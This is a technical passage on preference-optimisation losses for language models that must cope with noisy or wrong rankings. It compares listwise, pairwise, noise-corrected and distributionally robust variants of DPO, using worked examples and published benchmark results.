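Suppose that half the judges rank D first, the other half rank it last, and all of them order A, B and C at random. D beats each of the others half the time, so the split-pair method gives all four responses the same score. The full likelihood puts D 0.42 below the others, because last place lowers a response's score more than first place raises it. This gap implies that D wins only 40% of its comparisons. Neither method describes these judges well, since D comes first in half the rankings, but the split-pair scores imply 25% and the full likelihood 18%.

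In this example, the full likelihood needs 6% fewer rankings but leaves an error in D's score that never shrinks. Split pairs are the safer choice when developers suspect that some responses divide the judges or that some rankings are badly wrong. If the noise is close to what Plackett-Luce describes, the full likelihood is slightly better.

Scores can also be accurate on average and still lead to poor choices of response. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which always choosing the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however many comparisons the dataset contains. The data hardly cover one of the responses, so a few chance results can give it too high a score. They solve this by subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each score before choosing. They see the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model as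 a rough version of the same caution.

### Weighting by the size of the gap

A pure ordering gives a near-tie as much weight as a clear difference. The two example lists from Liu and colleagues, one labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, therefore produce the same Plackett-Luce gradients. The team proposed a loss called LiPO-λ, which goes back to pairs but gives each pair its own weight:

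$$\ell_\lambda=\sum_{i\text{ above }j}\Delta_{ij}\log\!\left(1+e^{-(g_i-g_j)}\right)$$

$$\Delta_{ij}=\left|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\right|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+p_i)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+p_j)}\right|$$

Here ψ is a response's quality label, between 0 and 1, and p is its rank under the model's current scores. The first factor grows with the gap between the labels. The second is larger for pairs that involve the top of the list. If the model already ranks both lists in the recorded order, the pair of best and worst responses has a weight of 0.49 in the first list and 0.0098 in the second, a fiftyfold difference.

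When LiPO averages a response's win probabilities, it includes a comparison of the response with itself, counted as 0.5. With the scores in the worked example, this gives labels of 0.67 for A, 0.56 for B, 0.44 for C and 0.33 for D. The pair of C and D then carries less than 2% of the total weight, compared with 17% if all six pairs counted equally, so ranking these two nearly tied responses in the wrong order has almost no effect on training.

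The pair of A and D carries 46% of the weight, so a serious mistake does more damage than it would with equal weights. If the labeller swaps the labels of A and D, five of the six pairs are wrong, and those five carry 96% of the weight instead of 83%. LiPO-λ is therefore useful when most errors are between nearly tied answers and those answers have similar labels. It does not protect against a reward model that gives a long, bad answer a very high score.

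Liu and colleagues assumed that their reward model's feedback was reliable, but the ranking model that labelled their lists matched only 73% of held-out human judgements on summaries and 70% on dialogue. Averaging the comparisons reduces the effect of some of these errors, because one misjudged comparison in a list of eight can move a label by at most an eighth. It would not remove a systematic preference. When people supply only an order, the same formula spaces the labels evenly, which again hides near-ties.

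Song and colleagues used gaps in a different way. Their method, PRO, keeps the successive choices of Plackett-Luce but divides each score by a temperature. When the ranking picks response k, the temperature of a lower-ranked response i is

$$T_k^i=\frac{1}{r_k-r_i}$$

where r is the score from a separate reward model. Response k itself gets the smallest temperature at that stage. Dividing by T is the same as multiplying by the reward gap. At the last choice, between two responses, both scores have the same multiplier, so a gap of 0.05 produces about a tenth of the push that a gap of 0.5 would.

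The grading can be much weaker at earlier stages. PRO's scores are average log-probabilities per token, which are negative, so a large multiplier also reduces a response's softmax share. If every response in the worked example has an average of −1, the first stage lowers B, C and D with pushes of 0.21, 0.26 and 0.24. D gets only a slightly larger push than B, although its gap from A is three times as large as B's.

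PRO also includes an imitation term, which trains the model to reproduce the top-ranked response. Its weight is 0.05(K−1)², so it rises from 0.05 for pairs to 0.8 for lists of five. This makes a top-rank error more harmful, because the model learns to write the bad response as well as to prefer it.

When Song and colleagues removed the temperatures, the results hardly changed. On lists of three with one response from ChatGPT, the trained model's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 67.97 to 68.40. With one response from Alpaca, a weaker model, it fell from 58.72 to 58.40. Removing the imitation term as well lowered the rewards to 43.16 and 32.33. According to the team, both parts stop training from punishing responses that are nearly as good as the best one. But BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, also fell from about 22 to 2 on the Alpaca lists. The model's output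 had probably broken down altogether, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the temperatures handle wrong rankings.

### Training on a ranking metric

LiPO's weights come from a measure that search engineers use to judge a page of results. Discounted cumulative gain adds up the value of every item, with less credit for items further down:

$$\text{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{2^{\psi_i}-1}{\log_2(1+p_i)}$$

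NDCG is DCG divided by the highest DCG possible for that list, so it never exceeds 1. If the model ranks A, B, C, D correctly but the labels of C and D are swapped, NDCG falls from 1 to 0.994. If the labels of A and D are swapped instead, it falls to 0.84.

NDCG changes only when two responses swap places, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) replaced the sorting step with a smooth approximation, in which each response occupies several places at once with different weights. A temperature sets how sharp the sorting is, and at a lower temperature the loss approximates NDCG more closely.

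The sharper, more accurate approximations trained worse models, and Zhao, Wang and Yin suggest two reasons. Lists often contain several good responses with similar labels, and forcing these into a strict order can lower the probability of good text. A sharper approximation also has more flat regions, where the model learns nothing from a list.

Flat regions in the loss help when labels are wrong. If the model scores A far above D and a label ranks D above A, smoothed NDCG produces almost no gradient, while the Plackett-Luce loss produces a gradient close to its maximum. But smoothed NDCG also produces almost no gradient when the label is right and the model is confidently wrong, so it is poor at correcting mistakes the model has already learned.

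### Do longer lists help?

Liu and colleagues varied the list size on the Reddit summaries. Most of their losses did better with more than two responses per prompt, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew. With eight responses, they compared the trained models' outputs with the dataset's target texts. These are the win rates for a model of 770 million parameters:

| Loss, with lists of eight | Summaries, ranking model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, ranking model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
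|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weights | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

The ranking model also labelled the training lists, so scoring with it would favour a system that had learned its mistakes. PaLM 2, a separate language model, is a better check. By its scores, LiPO-λ led by only about one point on summaries, which is within the margin of error, and led equally weighted pairs by about three points on dialogue. When people compared summaries from the three models, they chose LiPO-λ 40% of the time, equally weighted pairs 19% and Plackett-Luce 16%. With a model of 11 billion parameters, the shares were 27%, 25% and 19%, so LiPO-λ's lead over equally weighted pairs fell from 21 points to 2.

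Zhao, Wang and Yin repeated the comparison with a different model, Qwen2-0.5B, and labels from a different reward model. They measured how often each trained model beat its own starting point, according to a third model that compares pairs of responses:

| Loss | 2 responses | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weights | 60.8% | 63.3% | 63.0% | 63.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | 60.1% | 63.6% | 62.8% | 63.0% |
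| LiPO-λ | 60.9% | 61.1% | 62.1% | 62.3% |
| Smoothed NDCG | 61.9% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 64.3% |

LiPO-λ again improved with every increase in length, but here it scored lower than equally weighted pairs. Most of the differences are too small to settle which loss is best. With two responses, the Plackett-Luce and pairwise losses are the same formula, and their results still differ by 0.6 points. The test set has 1,968 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.1 points.

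The gain from two responses to four is easier to believe for the equally weighted pairs and Plackett-Luce, at about 2.5 and 3.4 points. Going from four to eight added at most half a point for either. The shortest lists contained only the responses with the highest and lowest labels, and the longer ones added random responses from in between. Longer lists therefore brought more information but also more near-ties, so a loss that treats all pairs alike may gain less from them.

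No method clearly won with the larger Mistral-7B either. Under the same comparison model, the win rates were 85.3% for equally weighted pairs, 85.1% for LiPO-λ and 85.0% for smoothed NDCG. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, smoothed NDCG led with 87.5%, followed by LiPO-λ with 86.1% and equally weighted pairs with 82.8%. The models trained with smoothed NDCG and LiPO-λ also wrote longer answers than the one trained on equally weighted pairs, which may have helped them with a machine judge.

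These experiments show how the losses perform when the rankings contain only the errors that reward models ordinarily make. A later section covers tests with deliberately corrupted rankings.

### Learning only from the top

Some losses avoid errors in the lower places by ignoring those places. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, derive losses for judges who pick only the best response or rank only the best few. Under the multinomial logit model, the economists' name for the choice rule behind Plackett-Luce, the loss for a single best response is the first Plackett-Luce stage, and the loss for the top k responses is the first k stages.

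Swapping C and D doesn't affect a best-only loss, but nothing in that loss offsets an error in the top rank. If the judge picks D as best, the gradients on A, B, C and D are +0.46, +0.28, +0.17 and −0.90, so the loss pushes A, the best response, down harder than B or C. The full ranking D, A, B, C gives A a gradient of −0.04, because its second stage picks A from the remaining three and raises it again.

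The lower places in a ranking add little in some experiments. When Song and colleagues kept only the first stage of PRO's ranking loss, the average reward fell from 58.72 to 58.11 on the Alpaca lists and from 67.97 to 67.75 on the ChatGPT lists. These lists had only three responses, so this removed just one choice. Zhao, Wang and Yin found a larger drop when their NDCG loss counted only the top four places in lists of eight. The win rate fell from 64.3% to 61.9%, slightly below the result for lists of four.

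Tang and Feng also derive a loss from a Mallows model, which starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. For a single best response w, the loss is

$$\ell=-\log\phi(x)\sum_{i\neq w}\sigma(g_i-g_w)$$

The sum is a smoothed count of the responses that the model scores above the recorded best. It is 0.83 if the judge picks A and 2.17 if the judge picks D. The number φ, between 0 and 1, describes how widely rankings scatter for the prompt. When they scatter widely, φ is close to 1 and −log φ is close to zero, so the prompt has little influence on training.

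Each term of the sum lies between 0 and 1, which limits the effect of a wrong ranking when the model already scores the responses in the right order. If the model scores A five points above D and the judge picks D, the pairwise loss pushes the two scores together with a strength of 0.993, while the corresponding term of the Mallows loss has a strength of 0.007, before multiplying by −log φ. At the start of training, when all scores are equal, the same term has a strength of 0.25, so a top-rank error can still teach the wrong order to a model that has not yet learned to tell A from D.

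## Correcting the loss for wrong labels

Developers who know how often their labels are wrong can build that rate into the loss. In the simplest case, a random share ε of the pairs have their labels reversed. To correct for this, conservative DPO adds the loss on the reversed order to the loss on the recorded order, while robust DPO subtracts it.

### Adding the reversed loss or subtracting it

Let d be the implicit score of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser. The ordinary pairwise loss is ℓ(d) = −log σ(d), and the loss on the reversed label is ℓ(−d), which equals ℓ(d) + d.

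A label can name a response as the winner in two ways. Either the judge preferred that response and the label is right, or the judge preferred the other one and the label flipped. The probability of the recorded label is therefore (1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d), and minus its logarithm is the exact loss for noisy data. Taking the logarithm of each part separately gives a simpler loss, which by Jensen's inequality is never smaller than the exact one:

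$$\ell_{\text{con}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-d)$$

This is conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in a 2023 note. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) derives it the same way. Conservative DPO is a form of label smoothing, since its loss trains the model towards a probability of 1 − ε, rather than 1, that the recorded winner is better.

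Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss and rescale:

$$\ell_{\text{rob}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a flip rate of 25%, conservative DPO gives the loss on the recorded label a weight of 0.75 and the loss on the reversed label a weight of 0.25, while robust DPO uses weights of 1.5 and −0.5.

The robust loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over the random flips equals the loss on the correct label. To see why, let d be the score difference for the correct label. With probability 1 − ε the dataset contains that label, and with probability ε it contains the reverse, which swaps ℓ(d) and ℓ(−d) in the formula. The average is

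$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(d)-\varepsilon\ell(-d)\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-d)-\varepsilon\ell(d)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(d)=\ell(d)$$

The ℓ(−d) terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. The proof does not depend on the form of ℓ, so the same weights work for other pairwise losses and for training a reward model, as Chowdhury and colleagues point out.

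For A and D in the worked example, d is 1.5, the loss on the correct label is 0.20 and the loss on the reversed label is 1.70. With ε at 25%, the robust loss is −0.55 when the label is right and 2.45 when it is wrong. Weighted at 75% and 25%, these average to 0.20, which matches the loss on the correct label. Ordinary DPO averages 0.58 on the same noisy labels, and the conservative loss averages 0.76, which is further from 0.20.

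### What each loss teaches

Conservative DPO in effect applies the noise twice. Flips have already pulled the recorded win rates towards 50%, and the smoothed target pulls the model's probabilities further in the same direction. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers A's win rate over D from 82% to 66%. With plenty of such labels, the three losses settle on very different score gaps. The table also gives the strength with which each loss widens the gap between the recorded winner and loser:

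| Loss, with ε = 25% | Fitted gap between A and D | Push when the scores are equal | Push when the model has A 1.5 above D and the label agrees | Push when the label disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.32 | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.57 |
| Robust DPO | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.32 |

The push in conservative DPO is always ε lower than in ordinary DPO, and in robust DPO it is ε/(1 − 2ε) higher. At the start of training, when all scores are equal, the three losses push in the same direction and differ only in strength.

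Conservative DPO is more useful when each pair has only one label and the model is large enough to memorise it. The ordinary loss then keeps widening the gap, though ever more weakly. Conservative DPO stops widening the gap at 1.1, where the model gives the recorded winner a 75% chance, and narrows it if it goes past that point.

Robust DPO has the opposite problem. At a 25% flip rate its push never falls below 0.5, even on a label the model already fits almost perfectly, so a model that memorises its training pairs can lower the loss without limit by driving the scores in each pair further apart. Chowdhury and colleagues assume bounded scores in their theory, but in practice the developer has to stop training early or limit the scores in some other way.

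The problem depends on the shape of the loss. IPO, another pairwise method, penalises the squared distance between d and a target of 0.5. Applying the robust weights to IPO only moves the target to 0.5/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.0 when the flip rate ε is 25%.

### The price of removing the bias

The robust loss on a pair changes by d/(1 − 2ε) when its label flips, so its variance is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,d^2$$

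For A and D this is 0.32 at a flip rate of 10%, 1.7 at 25%, 13.5 at 40% and 56 at 45%. The denominator reaches zero at 50%, where the labels carry no information about which response is better.

Chowdhury and colleagues note that leaving out the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded without changing the best model. But it also shrinks the average signal by the same factor, so the signal is no clearer relative to the noise. The correction removes the bias but can't recover the information that the flips destroyed. Under their guarantee, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels, provided that the model's scores are weighted sums of fixed features and the training responses cover those features well. The same factor appears in Im and Li's analysis of uncorrected training.

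The correction also requires the right flip rate. If the true rate is 25% and the developer assumes 10%, the fitted gap between A and D is 0.84, which is still too small but better than with no correction. Assuming 30% gives 2.16, which is too large. Above about 34%, no finite gap minimises the loss, because at that flip rate A would win fewer than the recorded 66% of comparisons, however good it was. It is therefore safer to underestimate the flip rate than to overestimate it.

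Published noise rates can easily overestimate the flip rate, because they include the randomness that the ordinary loss already allows for. In the worked example, that randomness alone reverses 31% of comparisons. A developer who entered 31% as the flip rate would get a gap of 1.5 between A and B, three times the correct value, and no finite gap between A and D. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the rate as known in their proofs and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. Human labels can also help estimate it, as described in a later section.

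### Robust DPO in practice

For their main test, Chowdhury and colleagues used film reviews from IMDb. A GPT-2 model continued the first 20 tokens of each review, and the aim was to make the continuations positive, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. Four continuations per prompt gave six pairs. The team kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, which removed the closest near-ties, and flipped 40% of the labels. They also applied the corrections to a reward model and then trained the language model by reinforcement learning. The final average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

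| Training | Clean labels | 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 40% flipped, conservative | 40% flipped, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Robust DPO matched training on clean labels at all five checkpoints. Ordinary DPO scored 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 from 600 onwards, so its lead of 0.05 over conservative DPO may be due to chance. The spread of the scores suggests that nearly every review scored close to 0 or 1, in which case an average of 0.88 means about one review in eight was negative.

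The task is unusually easy because the tone of the review decides every label. The second test used dialogue data from Anthropic, with both corrections set to a flip rate of 10%. Robust DPO improved the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by 51% over its starting point, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. The methods ranked in the same order on the smaller GPT-2 model. The fitted gaps in the earlier table also follow this order, so the results may partly reflect how large a gap each loss produces, not only how well it handles wrong labels.

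### When some pairs are more likely to be wrong

A single flip rate is unrealistic, because judges make more mistakes on long or similar responses. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the rate vary. In their model, the judge first forms a preference that follows Bradley-Terry, and then something external, such as a distraction, reverses it with probability ε(x), which depends on the pair. Their flipping-aware DPO uses the exact loss for noisy data:

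$$\ell_{\text{FA}}=-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon(x))\,\sigma(d)+\varepsilon(x)\,\sigma(-d)\big]$$

Chowdhury and colleagues reject this form as biased, because its average over the flips differs from the clean loss. With enough data, however, minimising it still gives the correct scores. For example, at a flip rate of 25%, a model can reproduce a recorded win rate of 66% only by setting the score gap between A and D to 1.5, which is the correct value.

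It also reacts much less to labels that contradict the model. The push on a pair is

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon(x))\,\sigma(d)}{(1-2\varepsilon(x))\,\sigma(d)+\varepsilon(x)}\;\sigma(-d)$$

If the model scores A 1.5 points above D and the flip rate is 25%, this gives a push of 0.11 for a label that agrees with the model and 0.22 for one that disagrees, compared with 0.68 and 1.32 for robust DPO. If A is five points above D, a label that puts D first produces a push of 0.013. The push disappears at a flip rate of one half and reverses above it, so the model learns the opposite of the label's ranking. Robust DPO can't handle pairs with a flip rate near one half, because it divides by 1 − 2ε, which approaches zero.

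Like smoothed NDCG, though, flipping-aware DPO barely reacts to a correct label when the model is confidently wrong.

Xu and colleagues estimate ε(x) by logistic regression on the lengths of the two responses, their log-probabilities under the model, and their implicit scores, using the average and absolute difference of each. Training first fits the flip estimator using what the language model has learned early on, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. It then alternates between updating the estimator and the language model.

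But you can't tell from the labels alone whether a pair is a near-tie or a clear difference with many flips. If A beats B in 62% of comparisons, the reward gap may be 0.5 with no flips, or 1.5 with flips in 31% of cases. The estimator can separate these explanations only by assuming that flips depend on the chosen features. A judge who favours longer responses flips the label only when the better response is shorter. The estimator can't learn this pattern because its features stay the same when the two responses swap places. It can learn only that judges make mistakes when lengths differ.

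### A comparison at four noise levels

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the model's own scores to find suspect labels. It leaves the labels alone for the first 30% of training. After that, it finds the pairs in each batch that would have a much lower loss if their labels were reversed, and mixes in the reversed loss for a few of them. This amounts to conservative DPO with ε at zero for most pairs and as high as 1 for some, with a batch average of at most 0.3. CompassDPO also softens losses above the batch's 70th percentile so that a few extreme pairs don't dominate the update.

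The team trained Pythia-2.8B on about 27,000 pairs of responses with safety labels, after flipping up to 30% of the labels. GPT-4.1 mini then judged how often the model's response was safer than the preferred response in the dataset. A separate classifier counted unsafe responses. The comparison also includes Dr.DPO, one of the worst-case losses that the next section covers.

| Loss | Win rate, no added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | Unsafe responses, no added flips | Unsafe responses, 30% flipped |
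|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% | 60.3% | 71.3% |
| Robust DPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| IPO | 45.3% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 42.2% | 61.7% | 68.8% |
| Dr.DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

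CompassDPO did best at every noise level, but it was already almost 16 points ahead of ordinary DPO before any labels were flipped. With 30% of labels flipped, its win rate fell by 4.8 points, twice the fall for ordinary DPO. However, it kept about three quarters of its gain over the untrained model, which won 40.2% of the time, while ordinary DPO kept two fifths of a much smaller gain. When the team tested the two parts of the method separately, softening the large losses helped more than reversing suspect labels.

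The differences between ordinary, conservative and robust DPO are too small to rank the three methods. With about 3,000 test pairs, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The comparison may also be unfair to the two corrections, because it isn't clear what flip rate Liu, Yang and colleagues gave them. The team says it followed the original papers' recommended settings, which might not match the share of labels it flipped.

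On three larger models with no added label flips, robust DPO scored 7 to 13 points higher than ordinary DPO, while conservative DPO scored 1 to 10 points lower. The original safety labels probably contain errors, which robust DPO could correct for. A single pass through the data at a low learning rate may also have left ordinary DPO undertrained, and robust DPO's larger gradients may have made up for this. Running ordinary DPO for longer or with a higher learning rate would help distinguish these explanations.

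### Extending the correction to rankings

A pair has only one wrong order, but four responses have 23. Suppose that with probability ρ a random ranking takes the place of the correct one, and that all K! orders are equally likely, including the correct one. If the average Plackett-Luce loss over all orders is ℓ̄, the expected loss on the recorded ranking is (1 − ρ) times the correct loss plus ρ times ℓ̄. Solving for the correct loss gives an unbiased correction for a recorded ranking R:

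$$\hat\ell(R)=\frac{\ell_{\text{PL}}(R)-\rho\,\bar\ell}{1-\rho}$$

Chowdhury and colleagues published an equivalent formula, although their experiments used pairs. They define the noise rate as the probability that the recorded order differs from the correct one. Because a random order is occasionally correct, their rate is ρ(K! − 1)/K!. For four responses and a ρ of 25%, this is about 24%.

For K = 2, a random order is wrong half the time, so ε = ρ/2. The average loss ℓ̄ is half of ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d), and the formula becomes

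$$\frac{\ell(d)-\varepsilon\,[\ell(d)+\ell(-d)]}{1-2\varepsilon}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

which is robust DPO.

In the worked example, the average loss over all 24 orders is 3.56. With ρ at 25%, the loss on the correct order falls from 1.94 to 1.40, and the gradients change as follows:

| Recorded order | Loss used | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
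| A, B, C, D | Plackett-Luce | −0.54 | −0.22 | +0.10 | +0.67 |
| A, B, C, D | Corrected | −0.89 | −0.32 | +0.19 | +1.02 |
| D, A, B, C | Plackett-Luce | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.73 | −0.90 |
| D, A, B, C | Corrected | −0.21 | +0.24 | +1.04 | −1.07 |

A negative gradient raises a score, so the correction raises A's score more strongly in both rankings. But it also raises D's score more strongly when the ranking wrongly puts D first. The correction works only on average across many rankings and doesn't make any single wrong ranking less harmful. It also shares robust DPO's weakness when a model memorises its data, because the corrected loss falls without limit as the scores spread further apart in the recorded order.

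Averaging over all orders sounds expensive, since nine responses have 362,880 of them. But each stage of the Plackett-Luce loss depends only on which responses are left, not on the order in which the others went. The average can therefore run over sets of responses:

$$\bar\ell=\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\binom{K}{s}}\sum_{|S|=s}\log\sum_{j\in S}e^{g_j}\;-\;\sum_{j=1}^{K}g_j$$

Here S runs over every set of s responses. Nine responses have only 511 such sets across all values of s, and the calculation reuses the nine scores the model has to compute anyway.

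Assuming that all orders are equally likely is a bigger problem. It makes the complete reversal D, C, B, A as common an error as A, B, D, C, while real judges mostly swap responses that are next to each other in the ranking. If the only errors are swaps of C and D, the formula corrects for serious mistakes that never happened and pushes A too far above the other responses.

A more specific error model gives a more specific correction. Suppose the last two places swap with probability q and everything else is right. Let R′ be the recorded ranking with its last two responses swapped. By the same argument as for pairs, the unbiased loss is

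$$\frac{(1-q)\,\ell_{\text{PL}}(R)-q\,\ell_{\text{PL}}(R')}{1-2q}$$

The two rankings have the same loss at every stage before the last choice, so the correction leaves those stages unchanged and applies the robust pairwise loss to the last choice. In principle, one can derive a correction for any error process that leaves enough information to work backwards from, but it requires knowing how likely each wrong order is, which datasets with one ranking per prompt can't provide.

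### Soft targets

Conservative DPO gives every recorded winner the same probability of being better. If a judge supplies scores, the training can use a different probability for each response. Such a soft target assigns each response i a share qᵢ, and the loss is the cross-entropy between these shares and the model's:

$$\ell_{\text{soft}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i\log\frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}$$

The gradient on each score is the model's share minus the target share. Scores of 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0 give a soft target of 46%, 28%, 17% and 10%, and the gradient reaches zero when the model's shares match it. A hard target of 100% for A turns the loss into the first stage of Plackett-Luce. If the soft shares are correct, they give the same gradient as the average over many hard labels drawn from them, without the random variation from sampling.

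Soft targets reduce the harm from a mistake when the judge is also unsure. Suppose the model's scores are correct but a reward model gives D a score of 2.0 instead of 0. The soft target for D becomes 46%, and the gradient on D is −0.35, compared with −0.90 for a hard label that names D as best. If the reward model gives D a score of 5.0, the gradient is −0.84, so the soft target barely reduces the harm.

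Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, compares soft and hard targets on simulated data. ADPO, or Anchored DPO, applies the soft loss to log-probability ratios between the trained model and a reference model, the "anchor". Small neural networks learned to choose among four items in 12 scenarios, which combined four kinds of noise with three levels of severity. The measure, WinMass, is the share that the model gives to the truly best item, and guessing would score 0.25. These are the averages over ten runs at the highest severity:

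| Noise | No reference, soft pairs | No reference, hard pairs | Reference, soft pairs | Reference, hard pairs | Reference, better list method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, with 20% outliers | 0.375 | 0.418 | 0.725 | 0.675 | 0.734 |
| Different training and test data | 0.685 | 0.705 | 0.769 | 0.755 | 0.733 |
| 20% of winners flipped | 0.542 | 0.559 | 0.714 | 0.702 | 0.743 |
| Cauchy, with rare huge errors | 0.513 | 0.508 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.735 |

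The headline gain of up to 93% over "standard DPO" comes from comparing 0.725 with 0.375 in the first row. But that baseline leaves out the reference model that ordinary DPO uses. With hard labels, the anchored pairwise loss is essentially ordinary DPO, so much of the gain only confirms that a reference model helps.

This reference model had also trained for 30 steps on clean data, so the anchored methods had access to correct labels that the baseline lacked. Wang acknowledges that this may be unfair and reports that the gain under Gaussian noise shrinks to 8–15% with a randomly initialised reference. Wang also states that the advantage persists when the baseline has a proper reference model, though by the paper's own formulas such a baseline would be the anchored pairwise method.

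The paper's counts of which method won are inconsistent. One version reports that listwise training did best in 9 of the 12 scenarios, but its table supports only 7. That version also puts hard labels ahead of soft labels in 8. In another version, the table does show listwise training ahead in 11 scenarios, but the lead over the better of the anchored pairwise methods is at most 0.056, and it is below 0.015 in three scenarios.

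The text of that version reports that hard labels win in 7 scenarios, but the result depends on whether the model has a reference. Without one, hard labels lead in 10 of the 12 scenarios in the table. With one, soft labels lead in 9 of 12, including every scenario at the highest severity. Wang nevertheless recommends hard pairwise labels for Gaussian noise with outliers, where soft labels did better at all three severity levels when the model had a reference.

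WinMass favours hard labels. In the worked example, a model that matched the soft target perfectly would score only 0.46, while a hard target could push the score towards 1 without improving the order. Soft labels still did better with a reference model, which is a point in their favour. But the largest of these networks had about 260,000 parameters, none generated text, and the noise was artificial, so the results are weak evidence about language models trained on human rankings.

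## Training against the worst plausible ranking

The ranking corrections in the previous section only work if developers know how likely each wrong order is. Distributionally robust training only needs a limit, set by the developer, on how far the labels may be from the truth. It minimises the loss under the worst labels within that limit. In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu and colleagues apply this idea to the Plackett-Luce loss.

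### A limit on how wrong a label can be

A recorded ranking R amounts to a probability distribution over all K! orders, with all the probability on R. Wu and colleagues consider every distribution P whose total-variation distance from this one is at most ρ. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Here it has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,R)=\tfrac12\Big[\big(1-P(R)\big)+\sum_{R'\neq R}P(R')\Big]=1-P(R)$$

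The two parts in the bracket are equal, because any probability removed from R must go to other orders. The limit therefore means R has a probability of at least 1 − ρ under P.

An imagined adversary who wants to make the loss as large as possible can move up to ρ of the probability away from R. The best use of it is to put it all on the single order with the highest loss. This splits the robust loss into two parts:

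$$\ell_{\text{rob}}(R)=(1-\rho)\,\ell_{\text{PL}}(R)+\rho\,\max_{R'}\ell_{\text{PL}}(R')$$

In the worked example, the recorded order A, B, C, D has a loss of 1.94 and the worst order, D, C, B, A, has a loss of 4.94. With ρ = 0.1, the robust loss is 0.9 × 1.94 + 0.1 × 4.94, or 2.24.

The radius ρ limits how much probability the adversary can move, but not which rankings it can move it to. Few judges would rank four responses exactly backwards. If the adversary could only swap two neighbouring responses, the worst choice would be A, B, D, C, with a loss of 2.44, and the robust loss would be 1.99. Wu and colleagues leave such refinements to future work.

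### Finding the worst order by sorting

Checking every order would be slow, but the worst one is always the one that sorts the model's current scores from lowest to highest. The proof swaps neighbours in the list and watches what happens to the loss. Only the logarithms in the Plackett-Luce loss depend on the order:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{g_{(j)}}$$

Suppose the responses in places t and t + 1 have scores a and b, with a larger than b. Let S be the sum of the exponentials of all the scores below them. Swapping the two leaves the sums that start at place t or earlier unchanged, because they contain both responses either way. The sums that start at place t + 2 or later contain neither. Only the sum that starts at place t + 1 changes:

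$$\log(e^{b}+S)\;\longrightarrow\;\log(e^{a}+S)$$

Since a is larger than b, the loss goes up. Swapping a higher score with a lower one directly below it therefore always raises the loss, so the swaps end only when the scores run from lowest to highest. In the example, six such swaps turn A, B, C, D into D, C, B, A.

Sorting K scores takes time proportional to K log K. The model has already computed the scores for the ordinary loss, so the worst-case part adds almost no computation to training.

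### What the loss does to a pair

With two responses, the worst order is whichever one the model currently thinks less likely. Let d be the implicit score of the recorded winner minus that of the loser. Then

$$\ell_{\text{rob}}=\begin{cases}(1-\rho)\,\ell(d)+\rho\,\ell(-d) & \text{if } d>0\\[2pt] \ell(d) & \text{if } d\le 0\end{cases}$$

When the model's ranking matches the label, the loss is that of conservative DPO, a form of label smoothing, with ρ as the flip rate. When the model's ranking contradicts the label, the recorded order is already the worst one, so the loss is that of ordinary DPO.

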